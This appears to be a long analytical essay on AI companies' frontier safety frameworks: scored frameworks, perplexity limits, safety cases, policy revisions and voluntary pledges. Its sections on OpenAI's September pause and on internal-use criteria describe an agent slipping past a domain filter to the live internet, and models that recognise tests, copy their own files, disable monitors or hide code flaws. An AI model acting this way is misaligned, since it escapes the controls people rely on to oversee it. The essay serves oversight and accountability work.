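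McKee (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, wants more exact answers: a named person, a date, a number, and a stop that somebody has used or tested. The person must be able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse it, and must have something to lose by not acting. A company's "leadership" is hardly a named person, and if a decision went badly, its members could each blame the others.

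A criterion also has to specify which decision it governs. While a model is in training, a major danger is that it escapes its test environment or attacks outside systems, so the company needs to measure how well it can contain the model. Once staff start using the model, it works with real code, passwords and data, and the company needs to know whether anyone would notice it misbehaving. After release, millions of strangers can try to misuse it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides the company's safeguards in the same way and requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release. A model can pass at one stage and fail at another. For example, a model that refuses every request for help with a bomb may still use an employee's password to copy files it isn't authorized to access.

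A complete criterion covers three of the five questions about a roadmap: what the developer promised, who judges, and what happens after a failed test. It does not by itself let outsiders see the results or prevent the developer from rewriting the criterion.

### Twelve frameworks, scored

SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, has examined what the published frameworks commit companies to do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention and 100% for an exemplary treatment, with steps at 10, 25, 50, 75 and 90%. Firmer wording scores higher,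 so "we will" counts for more than "we may consider". Two researchers split the first round of scoring, and two others reviewed all the results. The team published its reasoning and the passages it relied on for each of the 780 scores.

Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated the score of an imaginary company that adopts, for each criterion, the best practice found in any of the twelve frameworks. It would score 54%, three times the median, so companies could improve a great deal by copying one another, above all on governance, where the imaginary company scores 75% and the median real one 20%. Copying would help less with risk analysis and evaluation, the group of criteria that covers thresholds, where even the imaginary company scores only 39%.

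Stelling and colleagues found the commitments hard to check because many parts are missing. Thresholds often depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable definitions, and every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Companies tend to promise to develop safeguards rather than specify them in advance. Readers often cannot tell who makes the final decision or who can veto it. Most companies also qualify serious steps, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". Several measure risk relative to their competitors, so if one company lowers its standards, the others can follow without breaking their commitments. The team concludes that the frameworks may work better as internal tools for companies than as a way for outsiders to hold them to account.

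There are good objections to scoring documents like this, most obviously that a company's framework doesn't show how the company behaves. A careful company with a thin document will score badly, and a company can score well and then ignore its document. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests, despite having committed to sharing evaluation results. Stelling and colleagues accept this objection, and also that they scored whether a company describes a process, not whether the process is any good. A company could therefore score well with a threshold so high that no dangerous model would reach it in time.

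People can also dispute the benchmark. Aviation and nuclear power developed their practices over decades, and the team calls its own standard aspirational, so a score of 18% does not mean that a company does 18% of what it reasonably could. Other assessors rank the companies differently. AI Lab Watch, which also looks at conduct outside the frameworks, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas SaferAI puts Meta a point ahead because Meta's framework makes more explicit commitments. SaferAI disclosed that it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third, but readers may still want to discount G42's score.

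The 54% is probably a little too high for the industry, because taking the highest of twelve scores on every criterion tends to select scores that were too generous. A weighted average is also an odd way to grade a framework, which works only as a whole. A framework with a good test and an exact threshold could score respectably and still stop nothing if nobody had the power to halt the run. The scores also describe texts from 2025, some of which companies have since replaced. These problems weaken the ranking much more than they weaken the complaint about wording, which anyone can check by opening a framework and looking for the person who can halt a training run.

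### A shared limit on capability

Altman and Brockman's proposal of November 30, 2026 would require developers to show their safeguards before passing each shared limit on superintelligence. Constantin reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. The proposal also tries to settle which property the whole industry should measure. To measure progress, Altman and Brockman favour perplexity, which they call their "closest approximation of model IQ".

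The argument for this measure comes from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published eight days earlier. Pachocki thinks surprising new abilities emerge mainly because models get better at compressing, or equivalently predicting, a very large body of data. If he is right, developers can watch one number and prepare for new abilities before anyone knows what they will be. This would fill a gap, because the companies in SaferAI's study scored almost nothing for methods of finding risks they had not already listed.

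Raschka (2026) explains the calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. If a model gives the correct tokens (words or fragments of words) at four successive positions probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.4, the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 0.92. Their average, 0.80, is the log-perplexity. Raising *e* to that power gives a perplexity of about 2.2.

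OpenAI publishes the logarithm of its models' perplexity, measured on code kept out of training. This figure fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70. A value of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, compared with 2.7 for GPT-3.5. He does not know what those capabilities will be, which makes it hard to argue for any particular limit. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

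A shared limit also has to mean the same thing at every company, but raw perplexity depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers their average log-perplexity per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, the negative logarithms of their token probabilities might add up to 104 for each. A model that divides the passage into 130 tokens would then have a log-perplexity of 104/130, or 0.80, while one that uses 150 tokens would score 0.69 and appear to have reached Pachocki's window. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, and OpenAI staff quickly replied that an adjustment was not hard. Companies would still have to agree on a test text and keep it out of their training data.

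A harder problem is that perplexity measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further to reason and carry out tasks. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, differ little on OpenAI's own chart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training, and a limit on perplexity would have allowed it.

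*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) analyzes mathematically how a less accurate model can have a lower perplexity. Suppose two models answer four yes-or-no questions. One gives the right answer a probability of 0.51 every time, so its preferred answer is always right, and its perplexity is 1.96. The other gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on three questions and 0.2 on the fourth, so it gets one wrong, but its perplexity is 1.51.

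Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting under Davidmanheim's post, worries that a developer could easily make a model's perplexity worse while barely harming the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is harder to game than most plausible measures, but agrees that a limit on pretraining alone is not enough. Ajeya Cotra of METR calls perplexity a natural metric to build limits around, and Pachocki himself wants limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". Perplexity seems most useful for deciding when a model needs more thorough testing before anyone uses it. A record low score is a good reason for such testing, but a higher score does not show that a model is harmless.

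OpenAI leaves most of the rest of its criterion unspecified, including the figure for the first limit, who would check compliance and the penalty for a breach. For the safeguard, Pachocki suggests that developers might have to produce a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out, before they go past the limit. But he, Altman and Brockman do not explain how a developer would show that its safeguards were enough. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. A company could mean this and still go past every limit if it judged its own safeguards.

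Stein-Perlman would prefer to cap computing power or require a delay before developers deploy a new model. He argues that researchers barred from training a stronger model can still accumulate better methods, so progress could jump as soon as the ban ends or someone steals those methods.

### Safety cases and the autumn pause

Developers will need an accepted way to show that their safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI proposes the safety case. According to Stelling and colleagues, developers usually argue that a model lacks dangerous abilities, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it has them, or that it is unlikely to attempt harm. Now that Astra has reached the Critical threshold, OpenAI can no longer argue that its models lack dangerous hacking abilities, so it has to rely on the safeguards or on the model's good behaviour.

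On September 28, 2026, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It offered early guidelines on technical safeguards, operating practices and incident investigation. It also acknowledged that these safety arguments would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The requirement would at least cover the later training that perplexity does not capture.

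One of OpenAI's own safety cases had failed eight days earlier. During a training run, an agent working on a search task with an offline copy of the web found a gap in the domain-name filtering and reached a public chatbot on the live internet, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI said its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. It stopped the run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It planned to resume work once it had confirmed the repair and done more red-teaming (attacking its own system to look for weaknesses). The pause ended on October 1. It was the company's second in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

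Because OpenAI's safety case set out what its argument depended on, the company could see which assumption was false when the agent reached the internet. But OpenAI had published no rule under which one agent reaching the internet would halt work on all its strongest models, so outsiders had no public criterion to compare the decision with. The conditions for restarting didn't specify what would count as meeting them either, and "additional red-teaming" could mean an afternoon's work or a month's. Outsiders couldn't tell whether eleven days was long enough, or whether OpenAI would do the same with a rival about to overtake it. In August, the company had already paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning and admitted that its safety rules were out of date, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported.

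OpenAI's judgment may have worked better than a rule would have. A published criterion might have stopped only the affected run, whereas OpenAI stopped much more, "at a real competitive cost" by its own account. A good criterion should therefore set a minimum and leave the developer free to do more. After the pause, OpenAI also described safeguards that an evaluator could check. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. An evaluator could test the cutoff by ordering a halt and timing the response.

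### Thresholds that depend on a forecast

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies if the company either observes the speed-up or expects it. In an amended securities filing on November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

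There is a good case for allowing this. If AI is speeding up AI research, a company that waits for clear measurements may get them only after the models it was worried about are already in use. Similarly, Stelling and colleagues want thresholds to include safety margins because dangerous abilities may appear unexpectedly. Anthropic's declaration also erred on the side of caution, since a company trying to avoid the requirements could have cited its current models as a reason to wait.

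If a threshold depends on a measurement, an evaluator can repeat it, but outsiders can't check a company's forecast this way. Another company could look at the same evidence, expect something milder and carry on, and nobody could show that it was wrong until much later. Outsiders can compare the forecast with METR's estimate of how much progress has sped up at Anthropic, but they can't learn from that estimate what the company expects next.

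A developer could keep the early warning and make it easier to check by writing the forecast into the rule. It might promise to treat the threshold as met once it estimates at least a 20% chance that its research will run at twice last year's pace within six months. It would publish this estimate every quarter. An optimistic company could still skew its estimates, but after a few years outsiders could see whether it had done so consistently.

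### A model that passes only at release

Suppose a developer finishes training a model in January. From February, its staff use the model to write code, run experiments and maintain the company's servers. In July the model passes every release test, and the company puts it on sale.

If the company's only safety criterion applies to release, it has kept its word. Yet for five months the model had access that no customer will have, and nobody had to show that this was safe. The July test results do not show it either. Release tests mostly measure how the finished product handles requests from strangers, often with filters that the staff version may have lacked. They would not reveal whether the model hid a flaw in the company's own code in March, and they come too late to prevent it. By July the model may also have helped to build its successor, or even some of the tests. If the company decides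 to use the model only internally, it never has to run the release tests.

The incidents of 2026 suggest that developers should worry about the period before a model's release. In August, OpenAI tightened its controls after an unreleased model reached outside systems during internal tests. The agent that got through the company's filter in September was still in training. Staff were already running Astra by August 7, when OpenAI restricted where they could use it, and the company declared the model Critical more than three weeks later. Even so, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written with Californian and European law in mind, applies its risk assessments to models that the company has deployed externally. It covers internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight.

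Developers can fairly object that they have to use a model to find out what is wrong with it, and that their own employees are safer first users than the public. This is a reason to set different criteria for internal use and release. A model that only staff can reach has less need to withstand manipulation by outsiders, but someone needs to monitor how it uses its permissions.

### An internal-use criterion in full

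The criterion below governs the move from research to staff use. If a model crosses a set threshold on perplexity and capability tests, the developer must show that its monitoring works. An outside evaluator has the model attempt 300 harmful acts in a sealed copy of the company's systems, and the monitoring must catch every one.

The number 300 is a compromise between rejecting weak monitoring and passing strong monitoring. Monitoring that misses 1% of such acts would catch all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99^300), but monitoring that misses one in a thousand would still fail about 26% of the time. Retakes also have to be limited, because with ten attempts, monitoring that misses 1% would pass at least once about 40% of the time.

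Planted acts may also be easier to catch than real ones. Pachocki expects models to get better at recognizing tests, and a model that recognizes one might not misbehave until it is over. Evaluators should therefore base the planted acts on real incidents and hide them in ordinary work.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Property | The model's general capability, compared with the most capable model we have released. |
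| Test | At the end of pretraining, and every four weeks while further training continues, an outside evaluator runs the capability tests in our safety framework. It also measures log-perplexity per character on a text that it keeps from us. |
| Threshold | The model does better than every model we have released, either on perplexity or on any one of the capability tests. |
| Safeguard | Staff may use the model only inside sealed research systems until our monitoring has caught all 300 harmful acts that the evaluator plants in simulated staff work, each within ten minutes. The acts include reaching the internet, copying the model's own files, switching off a monitor and hiding a flaw in code. |
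| Decision | Our head of safety, whom we name publicly, decides whether staff may use the model, and may not approve it if the evaluator reports a miss. The chief executive cannot overrule a refusal. Approval lapses after 90 days, or as soon as we train the model further. |
| Action | If our monitoring misses an act, or approval lapses, we withdraw the model from staff use within 24 hours. After a miss, we find and repair the fault before the evaluator tests us again with new acts. The evaluator publishes the result of every attempt within 30 days. |

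## Changing a published plan

The last of the five questions about a roadmap is how the developer may change it. Some changes come from learning. The company finds that an old rule measured the wrong thing, or used up effort that would have reduced risk more elsewhere. Others are retreats, in which the company could still reduce risk by keeping the rule but no longer wants to pay for it. One change can be both, and outsiders can't read motives, so they need signs they can check:

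- whether the company announced the change;
- whether it gave reasons, with evidence that others could dispute;
- whether the old text is still available;
- whether the change came before or after the old rule would have applied;
- whether the new rule is easier to meet.

A company can pass the first three tests and still be retreating, since it is easy to announce and explain a retreat and archive the old text. The fifth sign can make a reasonable change look like a retreat, because some demanding rules are bad. Timing is harder to arrange, but it isn't conclusive either, because people often notice what is wrong with a rule only when they are about to apply it. A change is more worrying when it makes a rule easier just as the rule is about to burden the company.

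### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic has revised its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, eight times, which makes it a good test of these signs. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards. It promised to pause training or delay release whenever it could build a stronger model before it could meet the safeguards for that model's level. If other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, Anthropic wrote, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming British interest in such policies, the company called the pause commitment perhaps the most notable part of a policy it was adopting "unilaterally".

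The first big revision came in October 2024, after Anthropic had reviewed its own compliance and reported several shortfalls, including tests finished three days after a three-month deadline. It then extended the testing interval to six months, explaining that quarterly deadlines had pushed teams towards frequent tests instead of thorough ones. Anthropic probably made this change because of what it had learned, although extending a deadline after missing it looks bad. It disclosed the miss itself, and being three days late gave it little reason to loosen the deadline.

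The changes of spring 2025 are harder to defend. In 2023, Anthropic had promised to define its tests for level 4 before it trained any level 3 model. It dropped that promise in March 2025 and activated level 3 safeguards in May. In the policy's changelog, it explained that capability thresholds do not come naturally in discrete levels. On its website, however, it called the revision minor. There it mentioned its new promise to reconsider its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, but not that it had dropped the old one.

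On May 14, Anthropic also narrowed the level 3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Anthropic argued that the main danger was large numbers of people misusing a model, and that a few employees able to steal one added little to that danger. It made this argument, which may be right, in the same month that the standard first applied.

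### The 2026 rewrite

The central promise was still in version 2.2, from May 2025, which said that if Anthropic could not show that its safeguards were adequate, "we will restrict model deployment and further scaling". Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a rewrite dated February 24, 2026, replaced that promise with a narrower one. Anthropic has since amended the rewrite four times, most recently in version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

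| Subject | 2023 to 2025 | February 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic will pause or restrict its work if it cannot provide the required safeguards. | It will delay as needed if it has a clear lead, or to match its rivals if all of them can show strong safety measures. | In other cases it "would strongly consider pausing". |
| Acting alone | Rivals' dangerous models do not excuse Anthropic's own (2023). | Anthropic recommends safeguards for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". | No change. |
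| Risk reports | From October 2024, reports on capabilities and safeguards support a decision on whether a model meets the required standard. | A report every three to six months explains whether the benefits of Anthropic's models justify their risks. All regular-clearance staff can read it unredacted. | At least 200 employees can read it unredacted. The public version discloses each redaction. |
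| Safety roadmap | None. | Anthropic sets public goals, which are not "hard commitments", and grades its own progress. | No change. |

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the rewrite. First, its tests often did not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not call the risk low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Second, governments had moved slowly on safety. Third, one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards for the higher levels. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that the strongest standard for protecting a model from theft was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would defeat the purpose,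 so it restructured the policy before reaching those levels.

The law and policy site Just Security, in *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (2026), accused Anthropic of having "quietly gutted" the policy's central safeguard. "Quietly" is unfair, since Anthropic published a long explanation the day it changed the policy. The blogger thezvi makes a better objection in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He writes that Anthropic now promises to make a good argument that its models are safe, but also decides what counts as one.

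Others have argued over whether the old promise was ever firm. A commenter under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* points out that if Anthropic had meant to pause only when others did, it could have written that from the start. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* also describes the original policy as a commitment to pause. But a footnote added in October 2024 let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards.

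The rewrite passes the first three tests fairly well. All the old versions are still on Anthropic's website. The site has marked-up comparisons for the minor revisions of 2026, but not for the rewrite. The evidence on timing is mixed. No pause was required at the time, but two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had written that it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of misaligned models. Anthropic published a report of that kind anyway, so it did not avoid that work by rewriting the plan.

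Anthropic learned something between 2023 and 2026, especially about how ambiguous its tests were, and regular risk reports are a gain for outsiders. But ambiguous tests are a reason to write better thresholds, not evidence that pausing would fail to reduce the risk from Anthropic's own models. Anthropic had already considered and rejected the argument about rivals in 2023. The rewrite looks mostly like a retreat on pausing, though Anthropic announced it openly.

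### A threshold and a delay

In July 2026, Anthropic also revised its threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is now crossed if AI progress runs at double its previous rate, or Anthropic expects it to, and automation is probably the cause. If effective computing power normally grows 9-fold in a year, double the rate means it grows about 81-fold, as much as it normally would in two years. The threshold is not crossed if AI speeds up research but other factors slow it down by as much. Anthropic reasoned that such a trend might simply continue, and it wanted the threshold to detect runaway self-improvement.

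The new version took effect on July 8. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of July 15 had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, although METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. The timing looks suspicious, but the revision did not let Anthropic avoid the issue for long, because the company declared the threshold met in November.

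On November 30, Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks to develop new protections. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that chief executive Dario Amodei might extend the delay if the company was "not satisfied" with its progress by January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the delay as a pause in general release, which would not by itself stop training or internal use.

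The delay shows that Anthropic will still hold back a model even without a firm promise to do so. But under the 2023 policy, outsiders could have asked whether Anthropic had met the standard for ending a pause, whereas now they can only rely on Amodei being satisfied.

### A roadmap that the company grades

The safety roadmap is less binding than the policy, but changes to it are easier to track. Anthropic keeps a dated list of every change to its goals and says it will "strive to avoid" making them less ambitious simply because it cannot carry them out. Its *Previous goals* gives the old wording alongside the company's account of what happened.

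One of Anthropic's best results came from an automated system for finding ways past its biological weapons filters. The goal was to match or beat the combined results of participants in its bug bounties, who are paid to find such flaws. Across eight questions and three generations of filters, the system beat the best human attempt in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. Anthropic had set the test in February and finished in October, almost three months early. It judged the result itself, but it had chosen the test beforehand.

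A security project went less smoothly. Anthropic set a May 15 deadline for listing the components it would need to work under extreme security and estimating their costs. Ten days before, it moved the deadline to September 30 so that staff could work on another security goal. The reason was sensible, and the other goal was arguably more urgent, but almost any company that can't finish something on time can say it had other priorities. In October, Anthropic reported that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components", but had not focused on physical security controls.

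Anthropic retreated most clearly on its alignment goal, which was due on October 1 and which it retired on October 19. It had completed much of the goal, but admitted that it had tested its alignment arguments less than it had intended. It had also stopped routinely checking samples of its training data against Claude's Constitution, the document that sets out how its models should behave, because the checks found nothing that other reviews had missed. That is a reasonable basis for dropping the checks, but it doesn't justify the reduced testing.

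The archive labels this goal "retired" and lists the other four as completed or fulfilled. None is labeled "missed", although part of the alignment goal was missed. The roadmap now has no dated goal under its alignment heading. Further down the roadmap, Anthropic still expects to be carrying out systematic alignment audits by the time AI can automate research, which it thinks could plausibly happen as soon as early 2027.

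### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI, like Anthropic, has tied its safeguards to what other developers do. Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the company could lower its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI first had to confirm rigorously that this had happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules, so anyone relying on the clause should check that the current framework still contains it.

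Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework was vaguer. DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

The case against such clauses runs as follows:

1. A commitment matters only if it sometimes makes a company act against its immediate interests.
2. A developer is most tempted to weaken its safeguards when a less careful rival is overtaking it.
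3. A clause that depends on rivals releases the developer in exactly that situation.
4. So the commitment disappears when people most need it.

The second premise is only partly true. Developers also cut corners to meet a deadline or please investors, and a clause about rivals doesn't excuse that. Whether the third is true depends on the clause's wording. OpenAI's clause would still have required it to do better than its rival, but Anthropic's 2026 policy sets no such minimum if a rival with weak safeguards catches up.

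Just Security quotes Anthropic's chief scientist, who said unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The argument behind this reply also has four steps:

1. The danger to the public depends on every developer's models, not just one company's.
2. If a careful developer stops, less careful ones will carry on.
3. The careful developer then loses its lead, and with it the ability to do safety research on the strongest models and to influence the industry.
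4. So an unconditional promise to stop could leave the world less safe.

This works best for misuse. Someone who wants help with a weapon needs only one model that will provide it, so a second may add little danger. It works less well for accidents, because each company that might lose control of its own system adds to the risk. Suppose a careful developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe this way and each of two rivals has a 2% chance. If the chances are independent, the total risk is 1 − 0.99 × 0.98², or about 4.9%. If the careful developer stops, the total falls to about 4.0%. Stopping would make the world less safe only if it pushed each rival's risk above about 2.5%.

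That could happen, for example if the rivals depended on the careful company's safety research. But the third step also leaves out what a company gains from restraint. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that responsible practices attract recruits, which pushes other companies to copy them, and that this works to some extent even for a company that isn't leading. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the November delay. That delay is only six weeks, though, and investors might react differently to a year.

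### Two developers with the same clause

Suppose companies A and B each promise to keep strong safeguards until the other weakens its own. If each can see what the other is doing, both will keep their safeguards, because neither may weaken them first.

But most safeguards are hidden from rivals. Suppose that every three months, companies A and B each have a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that the other has weakened its safeguards. Over three years they make 24 such judgments, and the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%. If A makes the mistake and lowers its safeguards, B can lower its own and correctly cite A's change as the reason. A can then cite B's change, and both can claim to have kept their promises.

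OpenAI's requirement to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's would limit the damage. After A's mistake, B could lower its safeguards almost to A's level, but A could not then use that as a reason to lower its own further. A rule that made both companies restore their safeguards once the mistake was discovered would be better.

A clause that depends on rivals should start from strong safeguards and require proof before any developer lowers them. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic promises to match its rivals' safety measures once all of them can show strong ones. If every developer made only that promise and all of them started with weak safeguards, each could wait for the others forever.

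### A fair rule for changes

Anthropic's rule for changing its policy already covers some of what outsiders need. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. Anthropic must publish the new version on or before the day it takes effect and record the differences. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists the changes since the previous report. But the company need not give a day's notice or ask outsiders what they think. Some statutes have their own rules on amending safety frameworks, but a developer can promise more than they require:

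> We will publish any change to this policy at least 60 days before it takes effect, showing the old and new wording side by side, along with our reasons and evidence. We will accept public comments for the first 30 days and publish them with our answers to the main objections. A change is a weakening if it lets us do something the old text forbids, or makes a threshold harder to cross. No weakening will apply to a model that we began training before we announced it. We may strengthen the policy immediately. This paragraph also applies to changes to itself.

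Under this rule, Anthropic could not have narrowed its security standard in the month that standard first applied. The old threshold for automated research would still have covered the models of July 15. In February 2026, the company could have dropped its promise to pause, but only for models it had not yet begun to train.

A company may discover that a rule is doing harm, for instance by forcing it to publish details that would help attackers, and sixty days may be too long to wait for a change. An outside evaluator could be allowed to approve an emergency suspension of up to 30 days. The evaluator should also decide which changes count as weakenings, because companies tend to describe their own changes generously. When Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in April 2026, it called the revision "mostly clarificatory" but acknowledged "some substantive changes" in the same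 changelog entry.

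## Voluntary pledges and whether they were kept

A voluntary pledge is a public commitment with no legal penalty for breaking it. A developer can make one alone, as Anthropic did in 2023 when it promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind, or with its rivals at a government's invitation. Of the five questions about a roadmap, the only one a reader can reliably answer from a pledge is what the developer promised. A breach may have informal consequences, such as embarrassment, but somebody else has to discover and judge it.

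### Why keep a promise that nobody can enforce?

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a promise is believable only if the listener can see that the speaker will still want to keep it when the time comes. A speaker who will be tempted to break it has to change his future incentives, usually by giving up some freedom. For example, a company needs the right to be sued, because nobody would lend to a borrower they could not take to court.

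Schelling also gives a stranger example, in which a kidnapper wants to let his victim go but fears the victim will identify him. The victim's promise of silence is worthless, because he will have no reason to keep it once he is free. Schelling suggests that the victim confess to a crime, or commit one in front of the kidnapper, so that each has something to hold over the other.

A voluntary pledge gives nobody an obvious right to sue, so its credibility has to come from something else, possibly the company's concern for its reputation. A purely self-interested company keeps a promise if doing so costs less than the expected loss from breaking it, which is the chance of exposure multiplied by the value of the customers, recruits and goodwill it would then lose. If keeping the promise costs $100 million and exposure would cost $1 billion, the company must expect a more than 10% chance of getting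 caught. The chance may be far lower than that for a promise about what happens inside the company. If the promise is vague, the loss from exposure is small too, because the company can deny that it broke anything.

A company may also keep its word because its rivals will stop keeping theirs if it doesn't. This reciprocity, too, depends on someone noticing a breach.

A company can also commit money in advance. Spending it, for instance on a large safety team, shows that the company was serious at the time, but the money is gone whether or not the company later keeps its promise. A deposit adds an incentive to keep the promise, because the company would forfeit it after a breach. With a deposit of *D*, the company keeps the promise when *C* is less than *q* × (*L* + *D*). None of the pledges described below included a deposit.

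### OpenAI as an oil company

The blogger Scott Alexander raised a different doubt about promises to be careful later. In Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, published in 2023, he compared OpenAI's roadmap to an imaginary statement from ExxonMobil. The oil company says that preventing climate change is its core value, and promises to do everything environmentalists want once climate change starts to be a real threat. Applied to OpenAI, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

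1. OpenAI promises to be very careful once AI becomes dangerous.
2. There may be no single, easily noticed moment when that happens.
3. OpenAI decides whether the moment has come, and has a commercial reason to decide that it has not.
4. Until then, OpenAI carries on with normal AI company work, which brings the danger closer.
5. So even if OpenAI is sincere, it may never reach the point at which it has to keep its promise.

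Alexander argued that even harmless chatbots used up the time researchers had to learn how to control superintelligence. Forecasters on the website Metaculus had moved their estimate for its arrival from 2043 to 2031, which left eight years instead of twenty, although he thought they had probably overreacted. He was answering the objection that OpenAI could reasonably build chatbots first and worry later, because the chatbots of 2023 did very little harm, whereas every fraction of a degree of warming does some.

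A better reply accepts that drawback and claims that moving fast early makes later development safer. Suppose the most careful developer has a two-year lead. It can use those two years to slow down only once, and researchers will learn more from studying dangerous models than from working on weaker chatbots, so it should save the lead until dangerous models exist. Fast research now might also use up the easy improvements, so that later progress has to wait for expensive new computers, which everyone can anticipate. And if a frightening but limited accident happens early, governments have more time to respond.

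Alexander doubted all of this. Developers' leads had lasted only months, and the safety researchers he knew already had more than enough to study. The plan also relied on companies turning into "model citizens" just when their products became most valuable.

The events of 2026 partly support both sides. OpenAI declared that a model had crossed its Critical threshold for hacking, and it paused training twice, which the imaginary ExxonMobil would never have done. That weakens the second and third premises, at least for hacking. But the argument for saving a lead works only if the developer still has one when the danger arrives. By autumn 2026, the heads of the leading companies were asking for everyone to slow down together, which suggests that none of them felt able to give up much of a lead by slowing down alone.

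Alexander thought people should thank OpenAI and hold it to its word. He called the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that had a better-than-even chance of building AGI "a great start", but asked who would decide whether a rival met those conditions. He wanted OpenAI to publish firmer criteria for when the promise applied, so that it could not change them later. The principles OpenAI published in April 2026 no longer included the promise.

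### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined them that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect their model weights (the files that make up a trained model), reward outsiders for reporting flaws, label AI-generated content, report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, research risks to society, and apply AI to major social problems.

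Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen companies. They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each using words from the commitments. A company got 1 for an indicator if they found documents it had published by the end of 2024 showing that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise. They ignored leaks and press reports.

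The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, equivalent to 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. On six of the eight commitments, at least one company scored 100%. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. The team found adequate evidence in only about 8 of 48 cases in that area, counting three indicators for each of the sixteen companies.

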